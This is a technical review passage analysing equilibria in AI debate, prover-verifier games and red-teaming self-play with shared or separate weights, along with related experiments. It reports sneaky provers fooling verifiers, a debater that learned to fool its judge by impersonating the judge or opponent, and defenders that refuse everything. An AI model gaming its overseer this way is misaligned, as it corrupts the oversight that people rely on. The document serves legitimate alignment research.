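The proof builds Bob's estimates by repeated correction. It starts by treating every combination of answers as equally likely. It then looks for a test, computed from Alice's strategy, that separates Bob's estimates from the truth by at least δ on average. It shifts the estimates to reduce this difference and repeats until no such test exists. Each round needs at most 9 · 2^q/δ² corrections, where δ = η/(2d + 1). The finished circuit replays all the corrections for every claim, and each correction requires calls to Alice.

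The circuit also has to store the test each correction used and the direction in which it moved the estimates. Choosing these requires the true answers, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that nobody could run the procedure. They prove only that a circuit of this size exists.

The soundness proof uses two tests in each round, one based on Alice's reward and one on the claim she picks and her next bet, so two bits are enough to record each correction. With q = 2, d = 3 and ρ = 4, there could be 4 × 10¹² corrections, which would take about a terabyte, as much as a trillion 8-bit weights. With ρ = 2, they would take about 4 gigabytes. These are upper bounds, and a better construction might need much less.

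The theorem therefore doesn't cover two models with the same number of weights and the same limit on reasoning. Bob needs far more computation than Alice, and stored information that fits her strategy and the questions she gets. Enlarging both models doesn't help, because Bob has to be larger than whichever Alice he faces. Giving only Bob much more time to reason would help with the computation, and training him against Alice might supply the information, but no theorem shows that training would find it.

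### Why Alice has to lead

The soundness half of the theorem guarantees that for every Alice there is a Bob who beats her, but the choice of Bob can depend on Alice. A Nash equilibrium would need a single Bob who holds up against every Alice.

In the first round, the correction procedure could account for every possible Alice at once, because the questions come from a fixed source. In later rounds, Bob has to estimate claims that Alice wrote. His estimates are accurate on average over this Alice's claims, but a different Alice could concentrate on the claims he gets wrong.

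The theorem shows that Alice earns about 1/ρ^(d+1) when she commits first, but it doesn't limit what she could earn if Bob committed first. A mixture of Bobs would close this minimax gap if, for every mixture of Alices, some Bob held that mixture to the same payoff. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it covers only one Alice at a time.

### A protocol with a simpler Bob

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, from October 2026, handles the same stable arguments with a smaller Bob. Alice splits a claim into smaller ones and states the answer to each. If the split isn't ρ-stable for an agreed ρ, Bob points this out and wins. Otherwise he picks one of the smaller claims at random for the next round, and after d rounds a human judges the last claim.

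Bob finds his probabilities by solving a linear program. It assigns a weight to each smaller claim, making the sum of the weights as small as possible while giving any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion a total weight of at least 1. The sum is at most ρ, and Bob picks each claim with probability proportional to its weight, so if Alice's conclusion is false, he picks a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ.

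Suppose Alice states that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, when in fact most don't. She must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so checking one of them at random finds an error with probability at least 17/66, or about 26%. If she states that only 50 papers support it, a single error would overturn her conclusion that most do, and Bob can reject her split of the papers as too delicate.

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a false answer loses at least 1 debate in 64. Repeating the debate 293 times catches the false answer with 99% probability, although the whole argument has 970,299 final claims. The paper also proves that no protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgement only by asking questions. For the same ρ and d, reaching 99% reliability takes at least 63 human judgements. This holds even if an honest Bob sees the entire argument, so larger debaters wouldn't remove the limit.

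This theorem does cover two networks of the same size. The guarantee against false answers holds for every Alice, and Bob only has to solve the linear program and choose at random. The honest Alice must be large enough to find a stable split of each claim and answer all the parts correctly.

The paper describes honesty as a dominant strategy for both players. This holds exactly for Alice, because she wins every debate if she is honest. Bob could do better in a single debate if he knew where the flaw was. His honest strategy is close to optimal only when the debate is repeated many times.

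The result also limits how often Alice can be wrong in an ordinary equilibrium. Since an honest Alice always wins, an Alice in an ε-equilibrium must win with probability at least 1 − 2ε against every Bob in his class. If that class contains the random-choice rule, she can be wrong on at most a fraction 2ε·ρ^d of the questions, and in an exact equilibrium she is never wrong. With ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 0.001, she could still be wrong on about 13% of them, so the guarantee is weak unless training comes very close to equilibrium.

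Bob's choice also has to be unpredictable. If he is a language model that tends to pick the first claim in a list, Alice can put her false claim further down. The random-number tools that helped models mix their strategies would help here too.

### Prover-verifier games

Anil and colleagues allow any set of provers and any set of verifiers, such as all circuits up to a maximum size, and the verifier may mix the strategies in its set. Their main assumption is that the set of verifiers contains a perfect one, meaning one that is complete and sound.

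Only two of the eight versions of the game that they compare have exactly the complete and sound protocols as their equilibria. In both, the verifier commits to a strategy first and sees the question afterwards. A verifier that sees the question before it commits can choose to give the right answer whatever the prover writes, so it learns nothing about checking.

The proof doesn't need convex sets of strategies. An imperfect verifier can't be a leader's best choice, because the leader could switch to the perfect one and the prover would respond with correct proofs. The perfect protocol is also a Nash equilibrium, because the verifier can't do any better. At a fixed size, the result therefore depends on whether a perfect verifier of that size exists.

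Kirchner and colleagues prove a similar result, their Theorem 1, for a prover with a helpful and a sneaky role. They assume that the provers include every deterministic mapping from problems to solutions, and they acknowledge that language models cover only some of these mappings. The proof needs this assumption because it changes the prover's solution to one problem while keeping all its other solutions the same. A network of fixed size usually can't do that, since the same weights produce all its solutions. The proof also assumes that the verifier makes no mistakes at equilibrium, but a small verifier may make some.

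*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) allows for mistakes by calling a proof system valid if the highest chance of rejecting a true claim and the highest chance of accepting a false one add up to less than 1. Its Proposition 7 states that a valid system then no longer has to be an equilibrium of Anil and colleagues' game, and an equilibrium no longer has to be valid.

The mismatch arises because the game rewards average accuracy, while validity depends on the worst question. The proof's example of an invalid equilibrium doesn't work as printed, because the prover could do better by switching to another of its strategies. But the problem already appears with a verifier on its own that picks at random between three rules:

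| Claim | How often it comes up | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claim A | 70% | accept | reject | accept |
| True claim B | 10% | reject | accept | accept |
| False claim C | 10% | reject | reject | accept |
| False claim D | 10% | accept | reject | reject |

If the verifier uses each rule a third of the time, it accepts each true claim with probability 2/3 and each false claim with probability 1/3, so it is valid. But the game's logarithmic loss is lowest when the verifier uses rule 1 a third of the time and rule 3 the rest of the time, avoiding rule 2, which rejects the most common claim. The verifier then accepts C as often as B, and the two errors add up to exactly 1.

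To fix this, Hammond and Adam-Day define a game called nip, in which the players can exchange several messages and their losses depend on the worst true claim and the worst false claim. They prove (Theorem 8) that a pair of strategies is a valid proof system if and only if it is an approximate equilibrium with the verifier leading. The theorem holds for any strategy sets that contain a valid system, including sets of fixed-size networks.

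The theorem is weaker than it sounds because its approximate equilibria are very loose. If a perfect proof system exists, changing strategy may reduce the prover's loss by almost 1, on a scale from −1 to 1. The verifier's two errors must add up to less than 1, which is the definition of a valid system. Tossing a coin gives errors that add up to exactly 1, so the verifier in such an equilibrium only has to do better than a coin toss.

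### Training towards a Stackelberg equilibrium

These results differ in who commits first and in what each player is allowed to be:

| Result | Who commits first | Debater or prover making the claim | Player checking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover-estimator debate | Alice | Any class | Circuits that call Alice many times |
| *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* | Order doesn't matter | Any class with an honest Alice who can answer every claim | Any Bob that can solve a linear program and choose at random |
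| Anil and colleagues | Verifier | Any class that can supply the proofs | Mixtures from a class with a perfect verifier |
| Kirchner and colleagues, Theorem 1 | Verifier | All deterministic mappings | A verifier that makes no mistakes |
| Hammond and Adam-Day, Theorem 8 | Verifier | Any class | Any class, if a valid system exists |

In prover-estimator debate, the estimator, Bob, moves second because he has to know the prover, Alice, before he can fit his estimates to her. In the prover-verifier games, the verifier moves first because it has to work against every prover.

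In training, the follower should learn faster than the leader, so that the leader always faces something close to a best reply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend several updates to Bob for each update to Alice. In prover-verifier games, the prover should learn faster. Hammond and Adam-Day cite a method of this kind that, with high probability, converges to a nearby Stackelberg equilibrium if it starts close enough. But the method requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every weight in the prover, which is impractical for large networks. Approximations that need less computation may fail to converge.

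Kirchner and colleagues' 2024 experiments roughly followed this order. In each round, they trained a new verifier on solutions from the original prover and the provers from all earlier rounds, then trained the prover against it. The models came from the GPT-4 family and worked on school mathematics problems, including 100,000 synthetic ones. The verifier in the main experiment was about a thousandth of the prover's size.

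They also tested each verifier by freezing it and training new sneaky provers against it with three different rewards. Two of the three attacks could still fool verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size until the fifth round. Verifiers a hundredth of its size resisted all three attacks after the first round, at least for the 8,000 steps that the experimenters ran.

Like the frozen-discriminator test for GANs, this directly tests one side of an equilibrium. The successful attacks show that the prover could still gain. The failed ones are encouraging, but they don't prove that no better attack exists, or show whether a different verifier would have done better as leader.

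In the one experiment with players of equal size, the verifier didn't become harder to fool from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, although they can't rule out poor training settings as the cause. Training was unstable when the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size.

The experiment also collected 15,983 judgements from contractors, who had at most 45 seconds for each. They became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions in later rounds. But the helpful prover solved fewer problems than one trained only to be correct. These results support the training method but are not evidence of an equilibrium.

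Hammond and Adam-Day tested their protocols on code in 2024. A verifier had to decide whether a Python program met its specification, and half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. GPT-4o played the provers and GPT-4o-mini the verifier, and both went through eight rounds of fine-tuning. The nip protocol and a version with two provers raised accuracy the most, by around 11% compared with a verifier trained alone.

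Part of this advantage may come from a weak baseline. The fine-tuning used only examples that the verifier had judged correctly, which made an already cautious verifier reject even more programs. Replacing some of its verdicts with the true answers during training made the verifier trained alone much more accurate.

They also counted the programs that a verifier misjudged in all ten attempts, which is closer to the worst-case loss in their theorem. Most protocols did much better on this measure than the verifier trained alone, and the version with two provers did best. But they didn't freeze either player and train a new opponent against it, so the experiment doesn't show how far the trained models were from equilibrium. They acknowledge that they didn't use the training methods designed for Stackelberg equilibria.

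## What changes when one model plays both sides?

The equilibrium theorems assume two networks with separate weights, but in debate training the two players are often one language model with two prompts. Kenton and colleagues, for instance, use roughly half of each training batch to improve Alice and the rest to improve Bob, but both parts change the same weights. Because neither player can change alone, the definition of an equilibrium has to be adapted.

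### One model against another

A player in the adapted game chooses a whole model w, and the prompt decides which role it plays. Let u(w) be the model's behaviour in the role that lowers the payoff, and v(w) its behaviour in the role that raises it. The opponent is a rival model w′ of the same size. The two models play twice, swapping roles, and w's score is the average of its two results:

S(w, w′) = ½ · [F(u(w′), v(w)) − F(u(w), v(w′))]

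In a debate, this is the average of w's win rates as Alice and as Bob, minus 1/2.

Swapping the two models only changes the sign of the score, so the payoff is antisymmetric, with S(w′, w) = −S(w, w′). A model therefore scores 0 against itself. The value of the game is also 0, because either player can copy the other's strategy. A mixed equilibrium exists under the same conditions as before. A pure equilibrium exists exactly when some model is unbeatable, meaning that no model of the same size scores above 0 against it.

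Sharing weights between the two players does no harm if one model can play both sides of an equilibrium. Suppose u\* and v\* are an equilibrium between separate networks, and one set of weights produces u\* under one prompt and v\* under the other. A rival can't push the payoff above V against u\* or below V against v\*, so the rival's average score is at most 0.

Using one model for both roles causes problems when playing one role well leaves it too little capacity for the other. Sharing a model also makes it harder to meet the condition for a pure equilibrium in *Parametric Open Source Games*, which is that each payoff be quasi-concave in the player's own weights. The average of two single-peaked payoffs can have two peaks, so the shared game can fail the condition even if each role meets it.

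### A game that loses its equilibrium

This example is original to this report. Each role has four possible skills. Rock, paper and scissors beat each other in the usual cycle, and a win scores 1. The fourth skill, safe play, scores 0 against everything. A model holds one skill for each role. Safe play uses so much of a model's capacity that no model can hold it in both roles, and learning it for one role doesn't help in the other.

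With separate weights, each network could play safe, and the pair would be an equilibrium. With shared weights, every model has a rival that beats it:

| Model (first role, second role) | A rival that beats it | Rival's score |
|---|---|---|
| Rock, rock | Paper, paper | 1 |
| Safe, rock | Paper, safe | 1/2 |
| Rock, safe | Safe, paper | 1/2 |

A model that is safe in just one role loses by 1/2, because the rival only has to beat it in the other role. A model that is safe in neither role loses by 1. So no pure ε-equilibrium exists with ε below 1/2.

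Mixing models restores the equilibrium. The mixture gives equal probability to the three models that play safe in the first role and play rock, paper and scissors respectively in the second. A rival in the second role always faces safe play and scores 0. In the first role, it faces rock, paper and scissors equally often, so it averages 0.

If training always moved to a best reply, it could cycle forever through six models: safe-rock, paper-safe, safe-scissors, rock-safe, safe-paper and scissors-safe. Each model beats the one before it but scores 0 against itself, so a chart of self-play results would be flat.

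A model with enough capacity to play safe in both roles would be unbeatable. Private randomness would also give the game an equilibrium, since a model could play safe in the first role and choose randomly among rock, paper and scissors in the second. This takes hardly any extra capacity unless each skill needs its own knowledge. The random choice must stay private because an opponent with the same weights could compute everything else about the model's next move.

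### Two roles pulling on the same weights

In practice, training moves the weights in small steps. For a model that plays both attacker and defender, let g_A be the gradient of the attacker's payoff against a frozen copy of the model, and g_D the same for the defender. Self-play with shared weights steps along g_A + g_D. Two separate networks stop changing only when both gradients are zero, but a shared model can also stop where the two are equal and opposite. Each role could then still improve if it had its own weights, so a specialist trained for one role might beat a shared model that no rival playing both roles can beat.

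La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, analyse this interference for Self-RedTeam, the method in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. There, one model both writes prompts meant to draw out harmful answers and replies to them. Their formula treats the attacker's objective as the exact negative of the defender's, so the two gradients could never point the same way, although the paper discusses what happens when they do. Separating two effects fixes the argument. After a small step of size η along g_D, the attacker's result changes by about

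η · (−‖g_D‖² + g_A · g_D)

The first term is the damage from facing a better defender, which would occur with separate weights too. The second arises only because the attacker and defender share weights. If it is positive, learning to defend also makes the model better at attacking. If it is negative, defence training weakens the attacker, and the defender then practises against weaker attacks.

### Shared and separate weights compared

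To test the idea, La Malfa and colleagues froze the original model and gave each role its own adapter, a small set of extra weights 1% to 3% the size of the model. Using Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, they compared this version with Self-RedTeam, which updates all the weights for both roles. The table gives the share of adversarial prompts from the WildGuard safety benchmark that drew out a harmful answer.

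| Model size | Before training | Shared weights | Separate adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 28.2% | 23.4% | 12.2% |
| 7 billion weights | 27.9% | 17.8% | 16.9% |
| 14 billion weights | 14.6% | 11.6% | 13.1% |

Separate adapters made the model much safer at the smallest size but not at the largest, and results on the other benchmarks at 14 billion weights were mixed. This would fit if the two roles compete for the model's capacity and larger models have more to spare, but three sizes are too few to establish a trend. At 3 billion weights, average accuracy on reasoning tests fell from 74.5% to 67.1% with the shared model, but only to 73.8% with separate adapters.

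The attackers differed more clearly. Against the same untrained model, the shared-weights attacker succeeded 18% of the time at 3 billion weights and 9% at 7 billion, while the attacker with its own adapter succeeded 35% and 24%. When each method's attacker faced the other method's defender, the shared-weights attackers succeeded 6% of the time at both sizes, and the attackers with their own adapters succeeded 17% and 18%. Each figure comes from 100 requests, and these gaps are larger than the few points that chance could easily explain.

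However, one method trains all the weights and shares them between the roles, while the other trains a few weights and keeps them separate, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. Testing a single adapter for both roles and two fully trained models would separate the two effects. The cross-play between methods also doesn't test for an equilibrium, because nobody trained a new attacker against either finished defender.

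Even at an equilibrium, the defender might not be useful. *Chasing Moving Targets* proves that at a Nash equilibrium the defender gives a safe answer to every prompt, but La Malfa and colleagues point out that a defender that refuses everything can satisfy this. In their version of the game, an unsafe answer scores −1, a refusal scores 0 and other safe answers score at least 0. If the attacker sends only prompts that deserve a refusal, a defender that always refuses earns 0, the same as one that would help with harmless requests. In actual training, half of the requests the attacker starts from are harmless, so a defender that refuses everything should lose reward on those.

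*When Actions Disappear* (2026) included a control with simple game-playing agents and found less effect from sharing. An attack that takes away some of an agent's moves did similar damage whether the players shared one table of learned values or had one each. In Leduc poker, a tiny version of poker, players with separate neural networks still collapsed under the attack. Sharing therefore didn't cause the damage, but these agents had far less to learn than a language model, so the result may not carry over to language models.

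Other researchers have used a separate model for each role from the start. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains an attacker model and a defender model together, in a game that isn't zero-sum. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains three copies of one model as attacker, defender and evaluator. It leaves open whether one shared model could fill all three roles, and says that training for attack would probably damage the model's safe behaviour. It also says that it doesn't analyse whether its game has an equilibrium.

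*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) instead trains one set of weights on both rewards, with a setting that balances their importance. Because the roles share weights, this setting determines which role's reward takes priority when the two conflict. If each role had its own weights, the setting would hardly matter, since multiplying a player's reward by a constant doesn't change its best reply. The paper calls the intended result an "equilibrium" of creative attack and robust defence, which is a looser use of the word than a model no rival can beat.

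### Debate with shared weights

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training debaters through self-play made judgements more accurate, after earlier attempts had shown no significant gain. Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment is a harder test, because the judge is weaker than the debaters and Alice has to produce the answer herself. They compared debate with training in which Alice faces the judge alone and with training on the true answers.

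| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Alice alone, rewarded by the judge | 72.6% |
| Debate with shared weights | 74.7% |
| Alice alone, rewarded for the true answer | 77.3% |

The gain at the peak is small and is based on four debate runs and three runs of Alice alone. The difference after the peak matters more. Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge and her accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or Bob. In debate, her accuracy stayed close to its peak for much longer.

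Giving both players the same weights didn't balance the game. When Bob could write as much as he liked, his critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this, although Kenton and colleagues think the limits also keep Bob from explaining subtle errors. They cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable. They suspect that Alice and Bob interfere with each other's learning, but they report no debate in which each player has its own trained weights.

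A steady self-play win rate can hide continuing change, as in the rock-paper-scissors example, so Kenton and colleagues had Alice from each stage of training debate Bob from slightly earlier and later stages, 5% of the training run apart. Alice kept improving against a fixed Bob until about 40% of the way through training, and Bob kept improving against a fixed Alice until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and the results showed no clear cycles.

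This is good evidence that the players had stopped making steady progress against each other, but not that they had reached an equilibrium, because both players in every match came from the same training run. Kenton and colleagues don't report freezing a late Alice and training a new Bob to beat her. They did train Bob against a frozen Alice, but she was the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they rewarded him for reaching the correct verdict or leading the judge to it, rather than for winning, as in the debate. He learned to recognise wrong solutions reasonably well but was slow to learn to convince the judge.

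The existing theorem for prover-estimator debate doesn't cover shared weights, because it requires Bob to be much larger than Alice. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou) presents the first version of that protocol that trains language models with reinforcement learning.

### Freezing one side

Kenton and colleagues also tried debates against frozen critics in preliminary runs. They found that these did no better than training Alice alone, and concluded that Bob must train alongside her. They also describe an experiment by Gould and colleagues that suggests otherwise. Gould's team selected the best of many samples instead of changing the weights, and found that adding a critic helped but optimising the critic added little. Selection can find only arguments the model already produces fairly often, so it may miss what training would eventually teach Bob.

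Another design uses one model for both roles but rewards only one of them. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) have a model answer a question, argue against its own answer in a separate context, judge whether the objection holds, and then give a final answer. Training rewards the answers and the judgment, which a program checks against the known solution. It never rewards the objection, so the model gains nothing from raising weak ones.

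The training was meant to produce a model that keeps a correct answer under pressure but gives up a wrong one. Before training, when the model was right and its challenger wrong, Qwen3-8B ended on the correct answer 53% of the time and Gemma-2 9B 25% of the time. When the model was wrong and its challenger right, Qwen switched to the correct answer 84% of the time and Gemma 93%, so both were mostly giving in to whatever the challenger wrote. After training, they gave up correct answers less often than the comparison models, by 25.3 percentage points for Qwen and 36.1 for Gemma, averaged over eleven challengers they had not trained against.

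This design avoids the equilibrium question. The objector earns no reward, so it has no best reply, and the training is an ordinary search for weights that score well. The objections still change during training because they come from the same weights. The results against outside challengers are encouraging, but those challengers weren't trained to beat this model. The method also needs known answers, but debate is meant to work without them.

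### Keeping past opponents

Two players that each train only against the other's current strategy can cycle without converging. This happened in *Energy as a Concealable State in Adversarial UAV Patrolling* (2026), where a drone guards an area while an attacker tries to exploit the moments when the drone must recharge. The paper therefore used neural fictitious self-play, which gives each player two networks. One learns a best reply, and the other learns to imitate all the best replies the player has used so far, weighting old and new ones equally. The second network is the player's final strategy, and it stands in for a mixture of the player's earlier strategies. The results on larger networks and Kuhn's theorem imply that a single network can do this if it is large enough.

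Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) study the theory behind such averaging in games with a vast number of moves in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*. A player's regret is how much better it would have done by playing the best fixed move all along. In a zero-sum game, if both players' average regret is small, their average strategies form an approximate equilibrium. One of the paper's algorithms has regret that grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, which matters when a move is a whole argument. Their debate experiments showed some benefit from the theory.

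Like DUEL, the debate training of Kenton and colleagues keeps no stock of earlier opponents. *GPT-Red* (2026) carries the results of self-play from one model to the next in another way. It used self-play on a very large scale to train an automated attacker, then used the attacker to make GPT-5.6 more resistant to malicious instructions hidden in its input. The paper reports that robustness improved when the attacker's search, the computing power for self-play and the range of training situations all grew together.

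### DUEL's training results

DUEL trains its Challenger and Solver as separate policies. Qiu and colleagues trained adapters on about 6,000 unlabelled images for 5,000 steps. On eight tests of visual reasoning, the Solver's average accuracy rose from 64.6% to 66.0%, compared with 65.5% for the two best rival methods that use no human labels. The Challenger reached 65.2%, and because the two policies have separate weights, Qiu and colleagues could use the better one. The method also improved three other models by 1.1 to 1.8 points.

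During training, the Challenger won about 60% of the time at first. The Solver then improved, and its win rate settled near 65% by step 2,000. Qiu and colleagues reasonably read this as a sign of continuing pressure from the Challenger, but two players that kept changing at the same pace would also produce a steady win rate. Qiu and colleagues prove that their game has a mixed equilibrium, but they don't measure how close the trained pair is to any equilibrium or compare the pair with a version that shares weights.

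### The case for sharing

The best argument for sharing one model is that it keeps the two sides evenly matched. Abbasloo and Cheng point out that a model learns little from a weak opponent, because it can dismiss everything the opponent writes, and that against a very strong opponent the best policy is always to give in. Two separate models that start out well matched can become unequal during training. When a model plays against itself, its opponent's general ability rises along with its own. Equal ability doesn't guarantee equal chances of winning, as Kenton and colleagues' long-winded Bob shows, but it does remove one source of imbalance.

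Sharing weights also takes fewer computing resources. Separate weights would double the memory for Kenton and colleagues' debaters, and Abbasloo and Cheng never have to run a second model. DUEL and La Malfa and colleagues show that adapters greatly reduce the extra resources needed to separate the players, but La Malfa and colleagues found that their adapters sometimes became unstable and produced strings of exclamation marks. They also acknowledge that sharing makes training more stable.

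Finally, a shared model stores only one copy of the knowledge that both roles need, so it may have more room for both roles than two separate models with the same total number of weights. The illustration above assumes that the two roles have nothing in common, which is the worst case for sharing. In a debate about mathematics, much of the knowledge needed to solve a problem is also needed to find a mistake in a solution.

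### What a test would look like

*Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (Leal, 2026) tests for equilibria directly in five games small enough to compute every best reply exactly. It measures exploitability, the amount a best-replying opponent would gain. The players use the kind of self-play behind DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego at master level. This method penalises a player for moving away from a slowly changing reference strategy. The median exploitability was 0.00005.

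When a game had many equilibria of equal value, the reference strategy determined which one the players reached. Self-play for language models often includes a similar penalty, as in the work of La Malfa and colleagues and of Abbasloo and Cheng. Nobody has shown the same effect in a language model, but if it holds there, the choice of reference model could influence whether a red-teaming game produces a helpful defender or one that refuses everything.

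The best reply to a language model has to be approximated by training a new opponent. When the two roles share weights, there are two ways to run this test. In the first, a copy of the model trains in both roles against the frozen original. If the copy averages clearly more than half the points, the original wasn't an equilibrium of the shared game. In the second, a separate opponent trains for each role and can use all its weights for that role. Kirchner and colleagues' attacks on frozen verifiers were of the second kind, but their prover and verifier had separate weights. Kenton, La Malfa and Qiu, each with colleagues, ran the three self-play experiments described in most detail here, and none of the three teams reports either test.
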